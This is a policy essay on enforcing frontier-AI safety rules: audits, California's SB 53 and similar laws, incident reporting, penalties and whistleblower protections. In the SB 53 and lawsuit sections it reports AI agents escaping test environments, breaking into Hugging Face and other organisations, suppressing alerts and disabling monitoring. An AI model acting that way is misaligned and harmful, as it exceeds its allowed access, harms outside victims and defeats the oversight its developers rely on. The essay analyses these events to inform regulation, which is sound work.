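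METR and Redwood had deeper access to OpenAI in a separate trial that summer, but less freedom to publish. For three weeks, one researcher from each studied the company's internal code and documents, always with an escort and on computers that never left the building. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive details, and this time the researchers could not disclose where. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers did not verify this.

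An audit raises a developer's chance of being caught only if its unfavourable findings reach a regulator, an independent board, customers or the public. Findings that stay private can make a company safer if it wants to be safe, but they do little to deter other companies from cutting corners.

### Voluntary audits and their critics

Voluntary audits have the advantage of already taking place. OpenAI's four evaluators signed their agreements more than a year before the Illinois duty begins. Audit methods are still changing quickly, and evaluators can revise a private agreement much faster than a legislature can amend a law. Companies may also be more open with evaluators they invite than with investigators. OpenAI's staff answered questions at a busy time and supplied data that no law required. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal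 models and extensive private information for a joint report on risk.

A company that volunteers for an audit also chooses what the audit covers, and the developers with the most to hide have the most reason to limit that coverage. The auditor never inspects conduct the company leaves out, so the auditor's skill has no effect on whether that conduct is found.

Critics also object to auditors who take money from the companies they assess, as Accenture does. Anthropic replies that the work is too urgent to wait for another source of money, and that funding should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter in September setting minimum conditions for independence. Under these conditions, an evaluator should not belong to a frontier company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. A developer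 could still choose and pay its own auditor, an arrangement that had poor results when the factories in Gujarat used it.

METR avoids that problem by refusing the companies' money. It did accept about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models during the Hugging Face investigation, but used it to analyse OpenAI's records. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has nonetheless questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. As the admission by Wijk and colleagues illustrates, any evaluator that needs a company's permission to enter has a reason to stay on good terms with it, whoever pays for its work. A legal right of entry would remove that reason, but pooled funding would not.

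Companies defend limits on the scope of audits by saying that evaluators could carry their secrets to rivals. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, counters that outside experts already inspect nuclear plants and aircraft, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. Secrecy is a good reason to restrict what an auditor publishes and to keep sensitive files on the company's premises, but a weaker reason to stop the auditor from asking how the company decided to release a model. Apollo's agreement is a reasonable compromise in one respect, because it lets Apollo list the questions it could not assess, which shows readers where the company refused access.

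The shortage of auditors may take longer to solve. Three people could not read the records of one incident in six days, and the same few organisations now work for several developers. Anthropic and Accenture have promised at least $400 million a year, enough to pay for about 400 audits at Brundage and colleagues' lowest price estimate for AAL-2. So the scarce resource is people who understand frontier models and don't already work for a developer. AI tools can help them do more in the same time, but the Hugging Face investigation showed that these tools were still unreliable in the summer of 2026.

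TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, objected that the Illinois law would make private auditors reach highly subjective judgements. The objection is reasonable, because the auditors are inexperienced and have no agreed standards. Auditors could start with factual questions, such as whether a promised test took place, and leave harder judgements until standards exist. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to inspect their work, like the one that inspects accounting firms in the United States.

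They also suggest ways to press developers to accept audits without a general legal duty. Government departments could refuse to buy AI systems from companies that have not had an audit, and could require their suppliers to carry insurance against AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to ask for audits. A developer could still refuse an audit or exclude awkward subjects from it, but might lose contracts.

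## Compulsory disclosure and incident reports

A law that requires developers to publish certain documents and report certain accidents leaves them less choice than a voluntary audit. It also costs the state little, because the developers do most of the work. But the information still comes from the developers, who have the most reason to hide it.

### How disclosure raises the chance of being caught

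A published safety policy gives outsiders a standard to check a developer against. Suppose a company privately plans to test each model for twenty days and then tests one for only five. An outsider who heard about the five days would not know that the company had broken its plan unless the plan had been published.

If the law requires a report with every model release, anyone can also see when a report is missing, because the releases themselves are public. This is how the Midas Project noticed the missing risk tiers at OpenAI. This works less well for accidents, because outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that reports none had none, overlooked them or concealed them.

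When false statements are an offence, the authorities also have less to prove. A prosecutor may need little more than the company's logs to show that it lied about running a safety test, whereas showing that a test was inadequate means persuading a court what an adequate one would have been.

Disclosure mostly strengthens the early links of the detection chain. With five links that each hold 80% of the time, the chance of being caught, *q*, is 0.33. If a compulsory document guaranteed that unsafe conduct left a trace and that someone looked at it, *q* would rise to 0.51. But a developer that cuts corners may also be willing to falsify the document, so disclosure works best against conduct that a company would rather not admit but would not lie about.

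### When a developer reports itself

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell show that an offender that cares only about money will confess if the penalty for confessing is lower than *qL*, the penalty it expects if it stays quiet.

Suppose a developer has skipped safety work, would lose $300 million if caught, and has a one in three chance of being caught. Hiding costs it $100 million on average. If confessing would also cost it the full $300 million, it keeps quiet. If the state lowers the penalty to $99 million for companies that confess, it confesses.

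This discount hardly weakens deterrence, because the developer now loses $99 million for certain instead of $100 million on average. It also saves investigators' time. If 90 companies have broken the rules and the state can catch 30 of them, *q* is one third. If 45 confess and the state still catches 30 of the other 45, *q* for those 45 doubles to two thirds, and the state can raise the price of confessing to just under $200 million.

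A company that reports its own violation can also start repairing the damage sooner, as Robert Innes pointed out in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (1999). For example, an AI developer that promptly admits a break-in gives the victims time to change their passwords.

Too large a discount for confessing would weaken the deterrent. If a developer that confessed paid only $20 million, it could profit from any corner-cutting worth more than that by doing it and then confessing.

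A legal duty to report works by making concealment more expensive. If a developer has to pay the full $300 million even when it confesses, the extra penalty for concealment has to exceed $600 million before confessing is cheaper. California's maximum penalty of $1 million raises the average cost of concealment from $100 million to only $100.3 million. A weakly enforced duty can still work when the company has little to lose by reporting, as with an accident that broke no rule.

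Competition authorities have the most experience with reducing penalties for those who confess. Companies in a cartel secretly agree to fix prices or share out customers. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has automatically spared from prosecution the first member to confess before an investigation begins, and applications for leniency rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Nathan Miller, in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), estimated that the policy raised the rate at which cartels were detected by 62% and cut the rate at which new ones formed by 59%. Miller inferred both figures from changes in the number of discovered cartels over time, because nobody can count the undiscovered ones.

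Members of a cartel confess partly because they fear that another member will confess first. A developer that rushed a test on its own has no accomplice, but it may worry that an employee, an auditor or a victim will report it. Offering a lower penalty for confessing before any of them goes to the authorities therefore gives the developer a reason to confess quickly.

### What California requires

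California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliated companies' revenue. The table is based on the text of the act reproduced by AGORA.

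| Duty | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review it every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | By the time of release |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part | Large developers | By the time of release |
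| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Always |

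The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control.

Few companies meet these definitions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that most of the requirements apply only when a developer passes both thresholds, and that by outside estimates only a few models had used enough computing power. The computing threshold is ten times the European Union's, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). The Reason Foundation warns in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that a fixed threshold will miss models that become equally powerful with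 less computing. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

The penalty clause also provides civil penalties only for large developers. A company that has trained a frontier model but earned less than $500 million last year must report critical incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but it faces no civil penalty under the clause if it breaks these rules.

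The summaries on internal use are the law's main source of information about models that nobody outside the company has seen. Companies send them confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, and they are exempt from the public records law, so outside watchdogs cannot tell if one is missing or contains very little. The office can, if it has staff who can recognize a good assessment.

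Developers may black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The requirement to keep the full version may matter more in an investigation than at publication, because it preserves evidence that a company might otherwise delete.

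Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, or $1 million every ten and a half minutes. A company at the $500 million threshold would take in $1 million in less than 18 hours. The attorney general could allege several violations at once, but canceling a gain of $100 million would take 100 penalties at the maximum.

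### New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The European Union's AI Act uses a different kind of enforcement.

| Law | Important dates | Highest fine | What officials can do |
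|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Review reports; sue |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Assess developers through a new office in the financial regulator; sue |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Receive auditors' reports; seek fines |
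| European Union, AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Demand documents; test models; order a company to restrict or withdraw a model |

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days.

The maximum European fine is much larger. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, it would be $1.5 billion, so a developer that kept a $100 million gain from cutting corners would still lose on average if *q* were above 0.067. The European Commission may impose much less than the maximum, and it has had the power to fine these developers for only four months.

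The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and can ask for access to the source code. SB 53 does not give Californian officials the right to do either.

European rules require extra safety work on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers who follow it must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. The code therefore covers some cyberattacks in which nobody is hurt. It requires less public disclosure than SB 53. Developers send their full frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, and need to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk.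 A watchdog such as the Midas Project therefore learns less than it does under SB 53, though European officials may learn more than Californian ones.

### The incidents that SB 53 did not cover

The first big test of SB 53's incident rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's summary of the state's later complaint (*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

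The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage. The attackers reached five of Hugging Face's customer datasets, which is serious but far below any of these thresholds.

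One part of the definition requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Whether the agents' conduct fits this description is a matter of judgement. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The same clause may apply to this. Incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

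A law triggered mostly by deaths produces little information about near misses. American aviation gathers such information through confidential reports, which pilots have sent to NASA since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional breach within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension for it, which is a working example of Kaplow and Shavell's discount for self-reporting. But pilots have a personal interest in avoiding crashes, and a company may not have as strong an interest in avoiding a distant catastrophe.

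Another weakness of the 15-day limit is that it starts only when the developer discovers the incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of its agents' escape before Hugging Face alerted it. Under SB 53, a developer that monitors its models poorly discovers fewer incidents, so it has fewer to report.

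In August, OpenAI proposed a partial remedy. It asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This was a change of direction for OpenAI, which had opposed a stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and later signed the narrower SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

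### What the lawsuit has uncovered

California sued OpenAI in November under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments, and that it broke its own internal policies. SB 53 also covers such conduct, but the state can seek different remedies under the older laws.

The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two entities would owe $400,000 in total. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person a company misled, and at that rate each entity would owe $2.5 billion for a million misled customers. It is uncertain how a court would count violations here. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. This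 could deter a company that a $1 million fine would not, although a court may find it hard to determine how much profit came from rushing tests.

The investigation has already revealed information that compulsory disclosure did not. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, it had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, so the public did not know about at least 53. This does not prove that OpenAI broke a duty to report them, since most may have been minor and SB 53 excludes even the Hugging Face attack.

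The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the inquiry by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had worked constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. He said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. That claim has some support, since Anthropic said in July that its own models had broken out of their test environments and got into three outside organisations.

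If the allegation of obstruction is true, it shows that a subpoena has limits against a company with a strong legal team. But the figure of 80 incidents came out within about two months of the first announcement of a formal investigation, after SB 53 had been in force for most of a year.

### Alleged breaches of published frameworks

SB 53 has made it easier for watchdogs to challenge a developer that departs from its own framework. The Midas Project's complaint in February 2026 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity capability, the first of its models to reach that level. According to the Midas Project, that rating required safeguards to stop the model itself from misbehaving, and these were missing.

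OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, which it did not believe this one could do. The case therefore depends on the meaning of a passage that OpenAI wrote, since the release and the high rating are not in dispute. An inspector with full access to the company could check how autonomous the model was but not settle what the passage meant.

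The Midas Project's September complaint about the missing risk tiers rests on simpler facts. Forlini reports that three releases lacked tiers in all four categories: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI says that its safety work is still based on its older Preparedness Framework, under which it rated Astra "critical" for hacking, the highest level. It says the framework with the tiers explains how this work meets legal requirements. That could excuse missing labels if the underlying assessments were equivalent. The Midas Project replies that the older framework does not assess loss of control, so there may be no equivalent assessment for that danger.

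If a court agreed with the watchdog, the maximum fine would be $3 million if it counted one violation per release, or $12 million if it counted every missing tier. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, so the Midas Project could not bring the case itself.

### How much developers disclose

Researchers were already scoring developers on disclosure before SB 53 took effect, and most did badly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues) rated companies on how much they reveal about their data, computing power, models and effects on society. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, each scored 14. Some of the questions changed between the two years, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. The index also covers many topics that have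 little to do with catastrophic risk.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises to the Biden administration. The average score was about 50%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17%. These scores probably understate what companies did, because a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it would have scored badly.

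Stelling and colleagues compared the twelve published safety frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best practice from each of the other frameworks would have scored 52%. This suggests that the standard is demanding, but that companies could improve a good deal by copying each other.

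All three studies cover the period before the Californian duties began, so they are a baseline for judging the law, not evidence that it has failed. Such rankings also need careful reading. OpenAI had shown the most evidence of keeping its promises in 2025, but it faced the most prominent accusations of breaking them in 2026. Its conduct may have worsened, but a developer that publishes more also gives its critics more to check. If a regulator investigated only where it found discrepancies, it would reward the developers that disclose least.

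### Paperwork, vague promises and secrets

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, fears that reports under SB 53 will become a formality. Large developers have to send regular summaries of internal risk assessments even when nothing has changed, and these will be useful only if the state analyses them. The cost is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and a report that nothing has changed can have some value, because the attorney general can pursue it as a false statement if logs later show that something had changed. But somebody has to see those logs, and the summaries will not deter anyone if officials merely file them.

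The objection that punishing broken promises encourages vague ones is harder to answer. A developer that promises twenty days of testing and does fifteen has broken its framework, but one that promises "appropriate" testing and does five probably has not. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies choose the rules and the law only makes them follow through. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise companies to make vague commitments.

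SB 53 makes it harder to loosen a framework unnoticed, because a large developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Zhu found that companies failed to identify most material changes clearly in their own accounts, so this requirement could help outsiders a good deal. It doesn't fix a framework that was vague from the start. The law lists subjects that every framework must address, including internal use and the security of unreleased weights, but lets the developer decide how much to do about each. Only a minimum standard set outside the company would remove the advantage of promising little.

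AEI, a conservative think tank, defends transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi similarly describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. In this account, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, and government bodies verify what the companies say. (Of the contributors to Ziosi's report, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the Californian office that receives incident reports.) This is a good argument for beginning with disclosure, but it is less persuasive as a defence of SB 53's present form, because the law gives officials few ways to verify companies' statements.

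Companies also worry about exposing secrets. An incident report may describe a weakness that attackers could use before the developer has fixed it. SB 53 therefore allows redactions, provides confidential channels and limits which officials can read the summaries on internal use. These protections also prevent watchdogs from checking the withheld information. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the report will not name the companies, so customers could not use it to identify and leave a careless developer.

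### California's proposed changes

On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom published recommendations from his administration and a panel of four experts. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent checks throughout a model's training and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This would directly address the problem of vague promises, but the standards do not exist yet.

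The recommendations would also require developers to report more kinds of incident and would cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. Covering more kinds of incident matters more, because a shorter deadline would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case if the attack did not count as an incident. A shorter deadline also would not help where a developer has failed to notice what its models are doing, unless the state also requires proper monitoring.

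A wider definition would bring in more reports, many of them about trivial events. Judging by OpenAI's 80 incidents, the number would probably be manageable. Even if five developers each had 80 a year, the state would receive 400, or about eight a week. Companies could still hide a serious case among minor ones, so each report should state what the model gained access to and whether the developer or an outsider noticed the incident first.

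Another proposal would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. The state could also limit the use of AI systems that design their own successors, and order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. A shutdown could take away the head start a developer gained by cutting corners, which a $1 million fine cannot do. The shutdown power would need careful limits, because a mistaken shutdown could harm a safe developer far more than a mistaken fine.

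None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly on full incident reporting and a shutdown power. Anthropic has welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law may override, or pre-empt, the states' rules. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

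Congress has considered blocking state AI laws more than once. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing them until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That November, 36 state attorneys general opposed a similar provision in the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. By October 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*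 (2026).

Supporters of federal pre-emption have a reasonable case against fifty different sets of rules. The same model reaches customers in every state, and a developer that has to report one incident under several definitions and deadlines has less time to deal with it. A single federal duty would also apply to developers wherever they were based, and could come with inspectors and larger fines than any state has set.

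SB 53 already allows such a replacement in its incident rules. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53. This avoids duplicate reports without leaving a gap when no reporting duty applies.

Pre-emption without a federal duty would have the opposite effect. The White House accord creates no legal duties, so a developer could stop publishing its framework or reporting incidents without breaking any American law on frontier AI. Developers that sell in Europe would still have to send reports to the Commission, but those reports are mostly confidential. A state might still be able to bring a case like California's, under general laws against deceiving the public, depending on how Congress worded the ban.

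## Employees who report

Outsiders depend on a developer for most of the records they check, but its employees write many of those records. An engineer who stopped a twenty-day test after five days knows the test is incomplete, even if the published report implies otherwise. A colleague may know that a manager ordered the stop to meet a release date, and such a motive is often the hardest thing to prove in court.

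Employees can also tell investigators where to look. A company's lawyers can argue for months over a subpoena for all its safety records, but they have less room to argue over a request for one log from one day.

### One employee's decision

Suppose an employee knows that the company has skipped safety work. Let *v* be the value, in money, that the employee places on what a report would achieve, and *w* the reward they can expect. Let *r* be the chance of retaliation and *C* its cost to the employee. The employee reports if

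*v* + *w* > *rC*.

Say the employee would give up $900,000 to stop the conduct but thinks a report has only a one in three chance of stopping it, so *v* is $300,000. Retaliation would cost the employee $2 million and is 40% likely, so *rC* is $800,000. The employee stays silent unless the reward exceeds $500,000. A law that made the company repay half the loss would reduce *rC* to $400,000, which still exceeds *v*. But if the employee were certain that the authorities would act on the report, *v* would rise to $900,000 and they would speak up without a reward or legal protection.

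An employee who reports a frontier developer could realistically lose $2 million. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) cites self-reported figures showing median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, roughly half of it in shares. Shares vest over several years and staff can sell them only at certain times, so an employee may have several years' salary at stake. Many employees also hold work visas that depend on their employer, so losing the job could mean losing the right to stay in the country.

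An unhappy employee can also resign, which is usually easier than a fight. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024, including two it had reportedly fired. Such departures leave fewer people inside who would recognise unsafe conduct and object to it.

### Ten witnesses

Several people usually know about a skipped test. If ten employees each have an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With a hundred such employees, it is over 99%.

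This calculation assumes that each employee decides independently. In practice, employees have the same managers and lawyers and hear the same rumours, so they tend to become more or less willing to speak up together. In every row of the next table, the average employee has a 5% chance of speaking up.

| How willingness to speak varies between companies | Chance that at least one of ten speaks |
|---|---|
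| It is 5% everywhere | 40% |
| It is 10% in half of companies and zero in the rest | 33% |
| It is 50% in one company in ten and zero in the rest | 10% |

Each witness may also leave the reporting to someone else. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the "volunteer's dilemma", in which everyone gains if somebody acts but each person would rather somebody else did. Suppose stopping the conduct is worth $800,000 to every witness, whoever reports it, and reporting costs the person who does it $400,000. A single witness would certainly report. If there are two witnesses who reason in the same way, each reports half the time and the chance of exposure is 75%. With ten such witnesses, each reports about 7% of the time and the chance of exposure falls to 54%. A reward for the first person to report makes waiting less attractive, because anyone who waits may lose it.

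### Who exposes corporate fraud

Employees have been an important source of evidence in other industries. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Excluding cases that management itself disclosed, employees exposed 17%, more than auditors (10%) or the US financial regulator, the SEC (7%). Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, and no group exposed close to half.

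Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that after reporting they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. This figure excludes employees who stayed anonymous, who probably fared better, and those whose reports never led to a public case.

Money also seems to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, an employee who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Much health care fraud falls under this law because the government pays many medical bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. The sample is small and health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

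Later research mostly supports the idea that rewards work. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, found that stronger financial incentives under the False Claims Act led to more lawsuits. The government also joined a larger share of them, and more ended in a settlement. One would expect the opposite if money mainly attracted weak claims.

Rewarding people who report misconduct can also deter it. Since 2010, the SEC has been able to pay 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects to people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Berger and Lee compared companies newly exposed to such a programme with companies already covered by similar state laws. They estimated that the programme made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely. In *Can Whistleblowers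 Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis estimated that whistleblower lawsuits that settled for $1.9 billion saved Medicare nearly $19 billion by deterring overbilling. These lawsuits succeeded, so the average one probably deters less.

Employees are also more likely to report if retaliation would cost them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* that workers filed more safety complaints when their state raised unemployment benefits. Those benefits would matter little to an AI researcher, but protecting their shares from retaliation might have a similar effect.

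A reward programme for AI would need larger fines than California's, which are capped at $1 million. If the state paid an employee 30% of the maximum fine, the reward would be $300,000. If a report had a one in three chance of leading to that fine, the expected reward would be $100,000, far short of the $500,000 in the example above. A 10% share of the maximum European fine on a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $150 million, but the European Union offers no such reward.

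Bounties for auditors worked badly in the race model because auditors stopped investing in quality once developers behaved. But a reward for employees can work even if it is hardly ever paid, because they learn about misconduct through work the company already pays them to do.

### The "Right to Warn"

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Staff who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the terms.

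In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give up agreements that ban criticism, to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

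### What SB 53 protects

California already protected employees who report a violation of law to a government agency or a manager. Under SB 53, a developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own safety framework or to report a critical incident, so employees who report these failures are now protected too. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the legal research institute LawAI considers this the law's main success for whistleblowers.

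SB 53 also protects some employees who warn of a danger that breaks no law. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk, which has the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion as elsewhere in the law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this, so an honest and reasonable mistake does not remove the protection. According to the law's text on FindLaw, the employee can report the danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

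Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. The developer must tell the employee every month what it has done about the report and update its directors every quarter, leaving out any director the report accuses.

An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report more likely than not contributed to their treatment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated the employee the same way without the report. A court can order temporary protection while the case continues, and must consider whether the employee's treatment would deter others from reporting.

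Critics object that only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can report a danger that breaks no law. LawAI notes that this could mean a large part of a company's staff or only a few members of its safety team, so an engineer who wants to report a danger has to guess how a court will read the definition. Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection under this definition, although developers often use them to test models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

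The threshold for harm is also very high. On a literal reading, an employee who expects 49 deaths has no protection unless the company has broken a law. An employee who foresaw OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face would have struggled to show a risk of $1 billion in damage. By comparison, New York's general whistleblower law can cover a serious danger to one person.

The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more, but the employee has to be willing to bring one.

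### The European channel and the federal bill

In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act. People can report anonymously and exchange follow-up messages with officials. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has protected people who report such breaches. It covers employees, contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It is less clear how much the law can help an employee in San Francisco whose American employer fires them for reporting.

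In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The table compares it with the laws already in force.

| | California | European Union | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, but only some for dangers that break no law | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
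| What they can report | Violations of law; catastrophic dangers | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law; serious dangers the company has not properly addressed; security lapses that could allow theft of leading AI technology |
| Outside recipients | State and federal authorities | The AI Office and national authorities | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
| Going to the public | No explicit protection | Protected in limited circumstances | No explicit protection |

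The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (US Congress, 2025) would give an employee who wins a case their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want changes. An employee who reports a danger would have to show that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it, so the company could defend itself by pointing to a token response. The bill doesn't cover violations of state law, even though the states have written most of the American rules for frontier developers. It also leaves out staff of independent evaluators and doesn't say whether "back pay" includes unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues propose fining companies that retaliate up to 1% of worldwide revenue, or up to $500 million for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

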